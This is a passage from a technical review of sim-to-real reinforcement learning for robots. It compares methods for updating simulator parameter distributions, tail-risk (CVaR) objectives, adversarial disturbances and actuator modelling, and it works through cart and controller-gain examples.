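If the designer had given the 6 kg cart a prior probability of only 0.1 and the other two 0.45 each, equal sampling would require importance weights of 0.3 for the 6 kg cart and 1.35 for the others. The same reading would then give the 6 kg cart a probability of 0.26 and the 9 kg cart 0.72. More readings could correct this, but they could not raise the probability of a mass whose prior was zero.

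### How caution fades

Suppose the cart weighs 6 kg and the readings average exactly 3 m/s². A fast policy gets a return of 80 on each of the two lighter carts and 20 on the heavy one. If we start from equal probabilities and leave out the normal fit, the belief and the policy's scores change as follows.

| Readings | Probability of 6 kg | Probability of 9 kg | Mean return | CVaR at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
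| 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 60.0 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 0.618 | 0.375 | 57.5 | 20.0 |
| 4 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| 6 | 0.953 | 0.047 | 77.2 | 51.5 |
| 10 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 79.6 | 76.0 |

The CVaR does not change until the heavy cart's probability falls below ε, so the gap between the mean and the CVaR widens before it closes. A cautious policy that returns 50 on every cart would have the better CVaR through the fifth reading, although the fast policy has the better mean from the start. Choosing by CVaR would therefore select the cautious policy until the sixth reading. That policy would return 30 points less per episode than the fast one on the real 6 kg cart, but 30 more on a 9 kg cart.

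With a continuous belief, the change is smoother. If the belief about the mass is normal with standard deviation σ, and the return falls by b for every extra kilogram, the mean exceeds the CVaR by

bσ · φ(z)/ε,

where z is the ε-quantile of the standard normal distribution and φ is its density. The factor φ(z)/ε is about 1.75 at ε = 0.1 and 2.67 at ε = 0.01. The same factor appears in the formula that Wang and Zhou derive for a CVaR applied at every step. Since σ usually shrinks as 1/√n with n observations, lowering ε from 0.1 to 0.01 can be offset by about 2.3 times as much data.

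This describes the per-model tail. Because EPOpt's algorithm pools episodes, part of its caution would remain even if the designer knew every parameter exactly.

### The hopper test

Rajeswaran and colleagues tested the update on a hopper whose torso mass and ground friction were far from the most likely values under the initial distribution. After 5 episodes on the target, EPOpt's policy could usually hop for a whole episode without falling, and after 11 it performed well. They estimate that ordinary training from random weights would need more than 20,000 episodes on the target to do as well.

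The target was a simulated hopper from the same family of models, so that family included the true parameters. The figure of 11 excludes the simulated episodes used to retrain the policy in each round. This is reasonable if robot time is the scarce resource, but it means the two numbers don't compare total computation. The test also didn't include a policy trained at ε = 1 with the same updates, so it shows the value of updating the distribution but not the value of the tail objective.

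Random candidates can cover the space of two parameters. Rajeswaran and colleagues warn that this takes more computation as more parameters vary, and that sampling from the prior works poorly if the prior gives the true values a very low density. They sampled uniformly in this test because the target was so unlikely under the prior.

Long recordings can also make the fitted distribution far too narrow. In the cart example, 1,000 readings would favor 6 kg over 9 kg by a factor of e⁵⁰⁰. With that much data, almost all the weight can go to the closest candidate, even when it is only roughly right. The tail objective then has little effect, because there is almost no variation left in the simulator parameters.

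### Matching trajectories

EPOpt's likelihood requires the robot's full state at every step, which is often unavailable on hardware. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, avoid this with a method called SimOpt, which compares only what the sensors record. They run the current policy on the robot and in many simulated models, then choose a new distribution P′ that minimizes

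E[D(simulated run, real run)], with p drawn from P′, subject to KL(P′‖P) ≤ δ.

D adds up the weighted differences between simulated and real observations over the run. The constraint keeps P′ close to the current distribution P, because a policy trained on P may behave erratically in very different models, and its runs there would be of little use for learning about the robot.

Chebotar and colleagues used SimOpt on two real robot arms. One arm had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a tilted hole, and the other had to open a drawer. For the peg task, SimOpt needed the joint angles and the peg's position, but not the rope's stiffness or the reward. The team reports reliable transfer on both tasks after only a few real trials. They trained on the average return, which they name as a difference from EPOpt, so updating the distribution can work on hardware without a tail objective.

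However, SimOpt's objective does not preserve uncertainty. The expected discrepancy is lowest when all the probability is on the parameters with the smallest discrepancy, so with a fixed policy and no limit on the step, P′ would collapse to a single model. The width of P′ therefore depends partly on the step limit δ and on when the designer stops, and the worst 10 percent of the models no longer corresponds to a 10 percent belief that the robot behaves like one of them.

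In *BayesSim*, Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019) do aim for a proper posterior, meaning a distribution over the simulator parameters updated by data, without needing a formula for the likelihood. They run the simulator with many parameter values and train a model to predict the distribution of the parameters from each resulting trajectory. They then give it a trajectory of states and commands from the robot. In their tests, randomizing over the resulting posterior worked better than over uniform priors.

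BayesSim suits a tail objective because its posterior can keep several separate explanations of the robot's data. If a heavy robot with strong motors moves like a light one with weak motors, the posterior can include both, while a single normal distribution might put most of its probability on the robots in between. However, the prediction model learns from simulated examples, so a real trajectory unlike any of them can produce a confident but meaningless posterior.

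### Searching for the best real return

*Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (Muratore, Eilers and colleagues, 2020) uses only the policy's return on the real robot, not trajectories. Its method, BayRn, trains a policy on one candidate distribution, measures the policy's return on the robot, and records the distribution and return. A Gaussian process, which is a statistical model, then predicts the real return for untried distributions and the uncertainty of each prediction. BayRn uses both to choose the next distribution. The Gaussian process needs about 5 to 10 measured policies before its predictions are useful.

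BayRn was tested on two machines. One is a Furuta pendulum, a rotating arm with a pole that the policy must swing up and balance. The other is a robot arm that must swing a ball on a string into a cup. Each method trained 20 policies, and each policy ran five times, for 700 runs in total.

On the pendulum, BayRn, SimOpt and randomization with fixed distributions all had median returns above the success threshold, but returns varied much more between policies trained with fixed distributions. On the cup task, BayRn did better than fixed randomization. SimOpt could not run on that task because the policy moved the arm as a function of time, without recording any observations, and an operator typed in the return after each attempt. Policies trained without randomization solved both tasks in simulation but failed on both robots.

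These results are strong evidence for randomization and more moderate evidence for updating the distribution. BayRn's final average values for the pendulum's masses and lengths were within about 5 percent of the manufacturer's, and Muratore and colleagues believe these small differences explain why the policies trained without randomization failed. If so, a single model with corrected values might have been enough, but they did not train a policy on such a model. All the methods they compared trained policies on average returns.

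SimOpt sometimes failed on the pendulum in a "downward spiral": an update moved the distribution to extreme values, the next policy was useless, and its runs produced poor data for the next update. BayRn is instead vulnerable to failed training, because the resulting low return on the robot lowers the Gaussian process's estimate for the distribution, even if the distribution was not the cause. Muratore and colleagues suggest repeating the training whenever the policy's simulated return is too low.

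BayRn's final distribution is the training distribution that produced the best policy, not a belief about the robot either. A range in it may be wide because that helped training. One could still add a tail objective inside BayRn and search over ε as another setting, but ε would no longer represent a share of plausible robots.

### Fitting to logged data

SimOpt and BayRn must repeatedly run partly trained policies on the robot. It is safer to fit the distribution once, to existing recordings. *DROPO* (Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki, 2022) does this with data from human demonstrations or other policies, then trains a policy that runs on the real robot without further updates.

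DROID, a method that came before DROPO, replays a whole sequence of recorded commands in the simulator from the start. A small error in the simulated mass can then put the robot in a slightly different position, where later commands make it fall even though the real robot stayed up. DROPO resets the simulator to the recorded state before each short replay, which stops errors from building up but requires a recording of the robot's full state.

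*Online vs. Offline Adaptive Domain Randomization Benchmark* (Tiboni, Arndt and colleagues, 2022) compared SimOpt, BayRn, DROID and DROPO on four simulated robots, from a hopper with 4 unknown masses to a humanoid with 30 unknown parameters. Some tests added sensor noise or fixed a few parameters at 20 percent below their true values. The methods that collect new data were limited by the quality of the current policy. For instance, if an arm never touches an object, its data can't be used to estimate the object's weight. The methods that use logged data sometimes failed when replaying commands.

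The theory for this approach is recent. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* analyzes the distribution P that maximizes

Σ log E[Pr(s′ | s, a, p)], with p drawn from P,

where the sum runs over recorded transitions from state s to s′ under command a. If the true parameters are in the simulator's family and the data can distinguish them from all others, the fitted normal distribution converges to the true values with zero variance. The proof also requires some regularity conditions, such as bounded parameter ranges. Without enough variety in the data, the fit converges only to the set of distributions that explain the recordings equally well. If no simulated model matches the robot, it settles on the best-fitting wrong one.

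The variance should reach zero with unlimited data, but this formula can give zero variance after far too few transitions. It assumes p is drawn separately for each transition, whereas EPOpt's likelihood uses one p for the whole episode. The fitted width therefore measures how much the parameters would have to vary between transitions to explain the data, rather than the designer's uncertainty about their fixed values.

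For example, take four readings of a cart's acceleration under the same force: 2.4, 2.8, 3.2 and 3.6 m/s². If the sensor's error has a standard deviation of 1 m/s², noise alone explains the scatter, so the best-fitting distribution has a mean of 3.0 m/s² and a width of zero. A Bayesian update from a flat prior would still leave a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². Training on the tail of the zero-width distribution is the same as training on a single model, apart from randomness within episodes.

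Limited data can also mislead the fit. If a robot's feet never slipped during the recordings, every friction value above some minimum explains the recordings equally well. A maximum-likelihood fit may settle on a high value and drop the slippery floors from the ensemble. A Bayesian update would keep all of these values in their prior proportions, so a tail objective could still guard against the lowest ones.

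*Bootstrapping* gives a distribution whose width does depend on the amount of data. In *Uncertainty-Aware Selection of Online Algorithms with Simulator Ensembles*, Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) resample logged episodes with replacement and fit a simulator to each new dataset. The spread of the fitted simulators reflects the sampling error and vanishes as the data grow. They use the ensemble to help select a learning algorithm rather than to train a fixed policy. In robot-control simulations, it led to more reliable choices than a single fitted simulator.

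Guo and colleagues also prove that a plain average over such an ensemble penalizes choices whose performance curves downward around the estimated parameters. In the earlier example, the fast policy returned 100 − 10d² and the cautious one 70 − 2d², so an estimation error with standard deviation s lowers their average returns by 10s² and 2s². This penalty shrinks as 1/n because s² does. CVaR adds a penalty for any slope in the return, which shrinks only as 1/√n. CVaR therefore favors caution for longer as data accumulate, which is useful only if the fitted spread is a fair measure of the uncertainty.

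### Updating within an episode

All the methods so far retrain the policy after an update. SIRSA, by Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, instead trains one policy in advance for many possible beliefs about the parameters. The policy receives the robot's state and an *uncertainty set*, described by a center and a width for each parameter. At every step, four neural networks each predict the true parameters from the latest transition and the current set. The average of their predictions becomes the new center, and their standard deviation becomes the new width.

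During training, SIRSA uses the critic described earlier to sort 50 parameter vectors from the current set and find the tail. On the robot, SIRSA does no sorting or training. The policy has already learned to act more or less cautiously depending on the set it receives.

Xie and colleagues tested SIRSA on simulated robots, including a half-cheetah with unknown torso mass, unknown joint friction and joints that sometimes failed to respond to commands. They used 20 starting sets and ran each policy on 50 robots drawn from each set. Averaged over ten training runs, the lowest of the 50 returns was 2,272 for EPOpt, 3,806 for a version of EPOpt that receives the starting set, and 4,146 for SIRSA.

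The tail objective contributed nothing to these three scores. Xie and colleagues trained each method at four tail levels and reported the best level, which in all three cases was ε = 1, the plain average. Most of the improvement came from giving the policy information about the robots it might control. Updating the set added 340 points, about 1.4 standard errors.

For EPOpt with a starting set, training more cautiously even lowered the worst return, from 3,811 at ε = 1 to 2,148 at ε = 0.25. This may be because the implementation stored past episodes and trained on those with the lowest returns, which can include many from poor early policies as well as those from difficult robots.

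SIRSA's own results by tail level are a better test, since everything else stays the same. The table gives the worst-sample return.

| Task | ε = 0.25 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.75 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving around an obstacle | 37.9 | 37.9 | 37.5 | 37.4 |
| Minitaur | 169 | 167 | 150 | 188 |
| Half-cheetah | 3,742 | 4,126 | 3,583 | 4,146 |
| Peg insertion | 81.1 | 83.4 | 76.2 | 73.5 |

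The tail objective helped most with peg insertion, where the robot can't learn the peg's size in time to use it. The robot must put the peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box accepts only small pegs, the farther one accepts all of them, and an episode is long enough to try only one. The robot can work out from its first movements how far each command moves the arm, but it can learn the peg's size only by trying a box, so the farther box is the sensible choice unless the peg is very likely to be small.

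Lowering ε from 1 to 0.5 raised the worst return by 9.9, or about 1.5 standard errors. The average return also rose, from 103.1 to 109.5. If training with ε = 1 had maximized the average return, no other policy could have had a higher average, so imperfect training probably explains part of the difference.

A simpler experiment tested the two kinds of parameter separately, using a point that had to pass closely around an obstacle without touching it. When only the point's speed was unknown, one step was enough to infer it, and a policy that did so and maximized the average return did better than EPOpt with a starting set. When only the obstacle's size was unknown, the policy could learn it only by colliding, and EPOpt did better. Caution remains useful for parameters that are dangerous or impossible to measure during the task.

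Xie and colleagues also tested the policies with misspecified starting sets, placing the true half-cheetah parameters outside the set, between 1.25 and 2 times its width from the center. As this distance grew, EPOpt with a starting set deteriorated faster than SIRSA. A version of SIRSA that maximizes the average also held up well, so SIRSA's advantage comes mainly from the updates.

SIRSA's set may be too narrow. Networks trained to minimize squared error learn to predict the average of the parameter values that fit the data. If the data contain no information about the peg's size, four well-trained networks can all predict the middle of the range, and their disagreement falls to nearly zero even though the size is still unknown. The policy could then stop acting cautiously about the peg's size when caution is still needed. Networks that predict a full distribution for each parameter, as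 BayesSim's model does, would avoid this.

### Relaxing caution on a schedule

Han and Feng (2026), in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation*, change the tail level as data arrive. Their policy infers a compact description of its surroundings from recent transitions, and a second network predicts the distribution of future safety costs. At first the policy uses only the highest predicted costs. As the description becomes more accurate, the policy averages over a larger fraction of the distribution, so ε rises toward 1.

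Han and Feng need a schedule for ε because their tail covers random outcomes within one inferred environment, and that randomness does not shrink with more data. A CVaR over a posterior becomes less cautious as data narrows the posterior, even if ε stays fixed. Han and Feng set their schedule in advance, using simulations that measure how the estimation error falls with the number of transitions. Unlike a bandit that picks ε by its reward on the robot, this schedule ties caution to how much the policy has learned.

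Both tests were simulated. In one, a robot had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, and in the other, a car had to follow traffic smoothly. Each table cell gives the reward and the safety cost in new environments.

| Method | Navigation (cost limit 10) | Driving (cost limit 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 83.2 / 35.9 | 405 / 21.6 |
| SPiDR | 43.4 / 11.2 | 280 / 18.5 |
| Han and Feng | 49.6 / 8.9 | 365 / 16.8 |

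Their method stayed within both limits and earned more reward than SPiDR, though rewards in the driving task varied widely. Another test in the navigation task removed only the schedule, so the policy weighed all outcomes equally from the start. Its cost exceeded the limit at first, then fell as it collected data. With the schedule, the cost stayed below the limit throughout. In this test, giving the tail extra weight mattered mainly early in deployment, before the policy had identified its surroundings.

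ε never reached 1 and stopped at about 0.75, because relaxing it further made no difference to the cost. Han and Feng prove that the policy is safe on average if its extra caution lowers the cost by at least as much as the estimation error can raise it. The proof assumes that the real environment lies within the training distribution and that the environment stays fixed during deployment.

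## When the real robot lies outside the ensemble

A real robot can differ from every model in the ensemble, even after a designer has updated the distribution with data. This can happen in three ways:

- A varied parameter lies beyond its training range. For example, a robot trained with up to 3 kg of extra load may have to carry 9 kg.
- The simulator includes the parameter, but the designer held it fixed. A team might vary the friction and leave the torso's mass at its nominal value.
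- The simulator cannot express the effect. Most recent simulators treat contacts as rigid, as Ha and colleagues describe, and no friction value turns a rigid floor into a foam mat.

A designer who suspects the problem can widen a parameter's range or start varying a fixed parameter with a small change to the training code. If the simulator cannot represent an effect, the designer must add new physics, learn a correction, or rely on a policy that happens to tolerate the effect. He and Xu consider these structural errors the hardest. One of their examples is touch, which depends on surface details too fine for standard robot description files.

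CVaR does not directly address any of these cases, because it only reweights models already in the ensemble. Proofs that cover robots outside the ensemble, such as the one for SPiDR, have to assume a limit on the mismatch. Without that assumption, only experiments can show whether a cautious policy stays robust on such robots.

### When robustness carries over

Rajeswaran and colleagues trained a policy for their simulated hopper at ε = 0.1, with the torso mass fixed at 6 while friction, joint damping and joint inertia varied. When they changed the mass in testing, the policy worked over a broad range of masses, though a narrower one than when the mass had also varied in training.

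One possible reason is that different parameters can have similar effects. A heavier torso accelerates less when the leg pushes off, and extra damping or inertia in the foot joint also weakens the push. A policy that has learned to correct for a weak push may do so whatever the cause.

The test compared this policy only with one trained on a single model. The robustness may therefore come from varying the other three parameters, and a policy trained at ε = 1 might also have been robust.

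Policies trained with ordinary domain randomization can also transfer to unfamiliar dynamics. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to push objects under randomized physics. They report that the policies could adapt to dynamics significantly different from those in training, and that the real arm pushed objects reliably.

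The results are less encouraging when the contact physics changes. In *Policy Transfer with Strategy Optimization*, Yu, Liu and Turk (2019) trained hoppers in the DART simulator, varying 2, 5 or 10 parameters, and tested them in MuJoCo, which computes contacts differently. Policies trained with ordinary randomization did not transfer in any of the three cases, even with some further training in MuJoCo. Policies that also received the last ten observations did no better.

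Their own method did transfer with 5 or 10 varied parameters. It trains a policy that takes the simulator parameters as an input, then searches for the input values that give the highest return in the new environment. These values need not be physically correct. For example, a low friction setting might work best even on a floor with plenty of grip, because it produces a careful gait.

In one set of tests, each search used 30,000 time steps, the equivalent of 30 full-length episodes. This is a modest amount of data, but some of the trial settings would probably make a real hopper fall. Yu and colleagues tested the method only in simulation.

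### How caution can backfire

A tail objective can also make a policy worse at handling an effect that the ensemble leaves out. Let x be a robot's distance from a target position. At each step the controller commands a correction of kx, and the motor delivers a fraction b of it:

x′ = x − bkx.

The designer chooses the gain k, and b is an unknown motor strength between 0.2 and 1. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − bk, so the error shrinks fastest when this factor is close to zero.

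The gain with the best worst case makes the error shrink equally slowly for the weakest and strongest motors. Setting 1 − 0.2k equal to k − 1 gives k = 1.67, and each step then multiplies the size of the error by at most 0.67. With k = 0.8, that factor can reach 0.84, so the lower gain is worse by this measure.

Now suppose that the real robot's sensor reading arrives one step late, which no model in the ensemble reproduces:

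xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − bkxₜ₋₁.

Substituting xₜ = zᵗ gives z² − z + bk = 0. When bk is greater than 1/4, the two roots are complex with magnitude √(bk), so the error oscillates, and the oscillation grows if bk is greater than 1. At b = 1, the gain of k = 1.67 multiplies the oscillation's amplitude by 1.29 per step, or about 165 over 20 steps. With k = 0.8, the amplitude shrinks to 0.89 of its previous value at each step.

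| How the designer picks the gain | k | Slowest factor without delay | Factor at b = 1 with delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over b | 1.67 | 0.67 | 1.29 |
| Lowest average squared error after one step | 1.45 | 0.71 | 1.20 |
| A deliberately low gain | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Worst case over b, with the delay simulated | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.83 |

The second row assumes that b is uniform over its range. Its gain of 1.45 also diverges at b = 1, so the worst-case objective is not the only cause of the failure. But that objective makes the failure more common, because its gain of 1.67 diverges for every b above 0.6, which is half the range, while the gain of 1.45 diverges for about 39 percent of it.

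The worst-case objective raises the gain because weak motors correct errors slowly. A delay requires a lower gain, so preparing for weak motors makes the robot more vulnerable to delay. If the worst case had been strong motors that overshoot, the same objective would have lowered the gain and helped with the delay. Training on the ensemble's worst models therefore helps with a missing effect only if that effect requires the same behavior as those models.

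In the last row, the designer adds the delay to every model. The worst-case gain falls to 0.69, and the controller is stable for every motor strength in the range.

### Updating when every model is wrong

Data from the robot may not reveal that the simulator lacks a physical effect. In the earlier cart example, the candidate masses are 3, 6 and 9 kg, the force is 18 N and the sensor error is 1 m/s². If the cart weighs 6 kg but dry friction, which the simulator leaves out, cancels 4.2 N of the force, the real acceleration is (18 − 4.2)/6 = 2.3 m/s². The 6 kg model predicts 3 m/s² and the 9 kg model predicts 2 m/s², so the wrong mass fits better, and its 0.3 m/s² gap is smaller than the sensor error.

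If n readings average 2.3 m/s² and the masses started out equally likely, the odds of 9 kg over 6 kg are

exp(n(0.7² − 0.3²)/2) = exp(0.2n).

After 50 readings, the odds are about 22,000 to 1 against the 6 kg model. A tail objective at ε = 0.1 can multiply that model's weight by at most 10, so it would still have less than a two-thousandth of the total.

As data accumulate, Bayesian updating puts increasing probability on the model that predicts the recorded data best. If the sensor noise is Gaussian with fixed variance, this is the model with the smallest mean squared error. Its probability depends on how much better it fits than the other models, so it can be high even when every model fits badly.

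The favored model may then fail in conditions the data did not cover. With a force of 36 N, the real cart accelerates at 5.3 m/s². The 9 kg model predicts 4 m/s², and the nearly discarded 6 kg model predicts 6 m/s², which is closer. Recordings with several different forces would have made the missing friction easier to notice.

Rajeswaran and colleagues conclude that updating a distribution leads to better policies than fitting a single model, particularly when there are unmodeled effects. However, they did not directly test updating in the presence of unmodeled effects. They tested updating on a target from within the simulated family, and their test with a fixed mass involved no updating.

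The simulator that predicts best may not produce the best policy. Anand, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call this an *objective mismatch* in *Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning Pathway for Sim-to-Real Optimality*, because designers fit simulators for accuracy but train policies for return. In the delay example, a designer using a single model without delay would choose k = 1/b. Setting b to 1.44 would give the good gain of 0.69, although no real motor in the example is that strong.

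Anand and colleagues therefore adjust the simulator to raise the policy's return in the real world. They calculate how a small change in the simulator parameters would change the trained policy, and combine this with an estimate of how the change in the policy would affect the real return. As with BayRn, the resulting parameters are not an estimate of the robot's actual physics. So far they have shown the method only on simple simulated examples.

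### Repairing the simulator

On real four-legged robots, delays and motor behavior have caused some of the clearest structural errors. In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained the Minitaur to trot and gallop. Their original simulator delivered sensor readings instantly, while the policy on the real robot typically received them 15 to 19 milliseconds late. As in the delay example, controllers that were stable in simulation could oscillate and fail on the hardware.

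The simulated motors were also wrong. The team first replaced the simulator's built-in motor control with the equations of an ideal motor, in which torque is proportional to current. The real robot then often sank to the ground or could not lift its feet. A real motor's torque levels off at high currents, so they added a curve to model this. To simulate the delay, they stored past sensor readings and gave the policy one that was as old as the delay.

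They compared three ways of training a trotting policy. For each, they trained 100 controllers and ran the three with the best simulated returns on the robot, three times each.

- With the original simulator, the controllers did well in simulation but poorly on the robot.
- Adding random pushes to the original simulator did not solve the problem, although each push was between 130 and 220 N.
- With the improved simulator and the same pushes, the controllers did about as well on the robot as in simulation.

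Correcting only the motors or only the delay was not enough. Once both were corrected, randomization helped. In the best group, which also used fewer sensor readings, the robot stayed upright and trotted more than three meters in all nine runs. Correcting the delay had made it an ordinary simulator parameter, which the team could then vary between 0 and 40 milliseconds.

The three-way comparison used random pushes rather than varied parameters, so it does not directly show that varying parameters would also have failed. But Tan and colleagues found that the two methods had similar effects in their other tests.

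Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) provide more direct evidence in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*. Their robot, ANYmal, has springs in its joints, which make the torque hard to predict. They trained a small neural network to predict it from the current and two earlier values of each joint's speed and position error. Collecting the data took less than four minutes because the robot's 12 identical joints together produced over a million samples.

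On motions similar to its training data, the network's average error was 0.74 N·m, compared with 3.55 N·m for a model of perfect motors. On motions from the finished walking policies, the errors rose to 0.97 and 5.74 N·m, so the network was less accurate outside its training data but still far more accurate than the perfect-motor model.

The team trained separate walking policies with the learned network, the perfect motors and a detailed hand-built model that they had tuned for more than a week. Only the policies trained with the network could walk. The others shook their legs violently and fell before completing a step, probably because of delays.

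All three used the same training procedure, with 30 versions of the robot that differed in mass, center of mass and joint positions. This variation did not make up for incorrectly simulated motors. Hwangbo and colleagues did not test a tail objective, but it would have been limited to the same 30 versions.

The policies also kept working for more than three months as the team added about 2 kg of equipment and fitted a drive with a spring three times as stiff as the original. A policy trained with a good model of the motors may therefore tolerate moderate changes to those motors.

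Building such a network requires torque measurements, which many robots cannot provide. Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *ASAP*, avoid them by learning a correction to the robot's commands. They applied the method to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, as follows:

1. Train a policy in the ordinary simulator, run it on the robot, and record the states and commands.
2. Set the simulator to a recorded state and apply the recorded command plus a correction from a second network. Reward this network for reproducing the robot's next state with small corrections.
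3. Freeze the correction network, add it to the simulator, and train the policy further there.
4. Run the new policy on the robot without the correction.

For example, if the simulated motors are too strong, the network learns to weaken the leg commands. The simulated robot then fails to jump when the real one would fail, so further training can adjust the policy. Gao and colleagues report that this method reduced the humanoid's tracking errors more than fitting or randomizing simulator parameters did, both in other simulators and on the real robot.

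The correction can reproduce only motions that some joint command could produce in the simulator, so it may not capture a foot that slips for other reasons. It receives only the current state and command, which may not reveal a delayed earlier command. It also learns only from motions that the first policy can already perform on the robot.

Other robots have used similar repairs. He and Xu cite a racing drone that beat human world champions after training in a simulator with corrections learned from real flights. *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling* (2026) uses better motor models to make four-legged robots run faster. Hardware design can also help. Ha and colleagues describe newer robots whose motors have low gear ratios and no springs, so controlling the current directly controls the torque. This should leave less room for simulator error.

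### Forces as a substitute for missing physics

A designer who does not know what the simulator leaves out can disturb the simulated robot and hope that the disturbances resemble the missing effects. Valassakis, Ding and Johns (2020), in *Crossing the Gap*, tested a simple version of this approach on a real Sawyer arm. They kept the physical parameters fixed and applied new zero-mean random forces at every simulated step.

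They compared this with varying up to 67 parameters. The arm had to reach a point, push a block to a target, or tilt a plate so that an object slid to a target. The table shows the results on the real arm for policies without memory.

| Training | Reaching | Pushing | Sliding | Object fell off the plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 4 of 21 | 4 of 21 | 0 of 7 | 7 of 7 |
| Varied parameters | 13 of 21 | 7 of 21 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
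| Random forces | 18 of 21 | 17 of 21 | 1 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Random forces, sensor noise and delay | 15 of 21 | 8 of 21 | 0 of 7 | 1 of 7 |

Random forces had the most successes in all three tasks and took hours to tune instead of days. But Valassakis and colleagues tested only one trained policy per method and task, and they conclude only that random forces did no worse than varied parameters. In simulation, the policy trained with varied parameters succeeded in only 55 percent of pushing attempts, against 100 percent for the one trained with random forces, so part of its disadvantage on the real arm comes from having learned the task less well.

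Policies that used recent history to infer the physics generally did worse on the real arm than policies without memory. The team suggests that the episodes were too short for useful inference. Another possible reason is that the real arm matched none of the training models, so the policies inferred the wrong physics from its motion.

Random forces worked on this arm, while random pushes failed on the Minitaur. The delay example suggests why. One can rewrite the delayed system as the original one plus an extra push:

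xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − bkxₜ + bk(xₜ − xₜ₋₁).

The last term grows with the controller's gain and the robot's movement, so when the robot starts to oscillate, the push grows and makes the oscillation worse. A random force doesn't depend on the controller, so training against it won't necessarily teach the policy to use a lower gain.

Random forces that change at every step also largely cancel out. Over 100 independent steps, their combined effect on the velocity is typically about 10 times that of one step. A steady force of the same size, such as unmodeled friction, has 100 times the effect of one step. Holding a random force constant for a whole episode would better represent a steady error like this.

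*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (RARL; Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) trains the robot's policy and an adversary in turn, where the adversary is a second policy that chooses the forces. The adversary observes the robot's state and receives the negative of the robot's reward, so it learns to push where the robot is weakest. Unlike independent random forces, it can push steadily in one direction or respond to an oscillation.

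"Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning" argues that nobody can list every way in which a simulator might be wrong, and that any such error acts like an extra force. The designer must still decide where the adversary can push and how hard. In the paper's hopper experiment, the adversary could push only on the foot. A missing effect that acts elsewhere, or with a larger force, may still make the policy fail.

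Pinto and colleagues present the force limit as a counterpart to the tail level, because a stronger adversary produces worse episodes. But the limit is not a probability, so it does not measure what share of plausible robots the policy can handle. If the limit is too high, training becomes unstable or the task becomes impossible.

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) was tested in simulation, with 50 policies trained per task. On four of the five tasks, its policies had higher average returns than ordinary ones, even when tested without disturbances. However, *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization* (2026) cites evidence that RARL can be unstable even on linear-quadratic problems. It also cites the criticism that RARL does not model risk explicitly, so it may not avoid catastrophic failures.

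### Adapting when the robot looks unfamiliar

Training against an adversary can make a robot too cautious in ordinary conditions. *GRAM* (Queeney, Cai and colleagues, 2024) therefore trains one policy with an adaptive mode and a robust mode. In the adaptive mode, the policy receives a short list of numbers that describes the current physics. In the robust mode, it receives zeros instead and trains against an adversary that pushes the robot.

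On the real robot, a network estimates the description from the last 16 time steps. The network also receives random numbers, which it has learned to ignore on histories like those in training. On unfamiliar histories, different random numbers give different estimates. The policy then receives

(1 − α) · robust description + α · average estimate,

where α falls from 1 toward 0 as the estimates spread apart. GRAM sets the scale from the spread in familiar conditions. It starts to lower α above the 90th percentile of that spread, and α reaches 0.01 at the 99th. In a familiar 1,000-step episode, the policy would therefore move at least slightly toward the robust mode on about 100 steps.

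The team trained policies for the Unitree Go2 on flat, solid ground, with up to 3 kg of added mass. The simulated tests included moderate changes, such as 6 kg of added mass or a 5-degree slope, and larger ones, such as 9 kg or a 10-degree slope. Scores range from 0 to 1.

| Method | Training conditions | Moderate changes | Large changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomization | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.43 |
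| Adaptive policy | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Adversarial training | 0.87 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| GRAM | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| GRAM without the run-time check | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Separate adaptive and robust policies with a switch | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.41 |

Most of GRAM's advantage over the adaptive policy came from its training. Without the run-time check, GRAM still scored 0.55 under large changes, so the check added only 0.03. When the team extended the training range to 9 kg, the ordinary adaptive policy did best with a 9 kg load. If a designer can foresee a condition, including it in training is better than relying on a robust mode.

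They also ran 105 trials on a real Go2. GRAM, adversarial training and the adaptive policy each succeeded in all 20 runs under four easier conditions. The harder conditions gave clearer differences:

| Condition | GRAM | Adversarial training | Adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 kg load | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Slippery surface | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Ramp onto foam | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

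This is good hardware evidence that adversarial training can help outside the ensemble. The load was three times the largest in training, and the simulator's flat, solid floor could not represent the foam. The evidence that GRAM beats adversarial training alone is weaker, because the difference between 15 and 12 could easily be due to chance. The hardware trials did not test ordinary domain randomization or a CVaR objective.

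Queeney and colleagues acknowledge that the robust mode still depends on what the adversary can do in training, so it may fail under more extreme conditions. The check can also miss a robot outside the ensemble, because it measures whether recent motion looks unfamiliar, and such a robot can move much like one inside the ensemble until conditions change.

A more direct check compares the robot's motion with the predictions of every model. In the cart example, the 9 kg model is the best of the three, but its predictions are too low by an average of 0.3 m/s². After 50 readings, this error is only 2.1 times the standard error of the average, which is weak evidence of a problem. By then, the Bayesian odds in favor of the 9 kg model are already 22,000 to 1.

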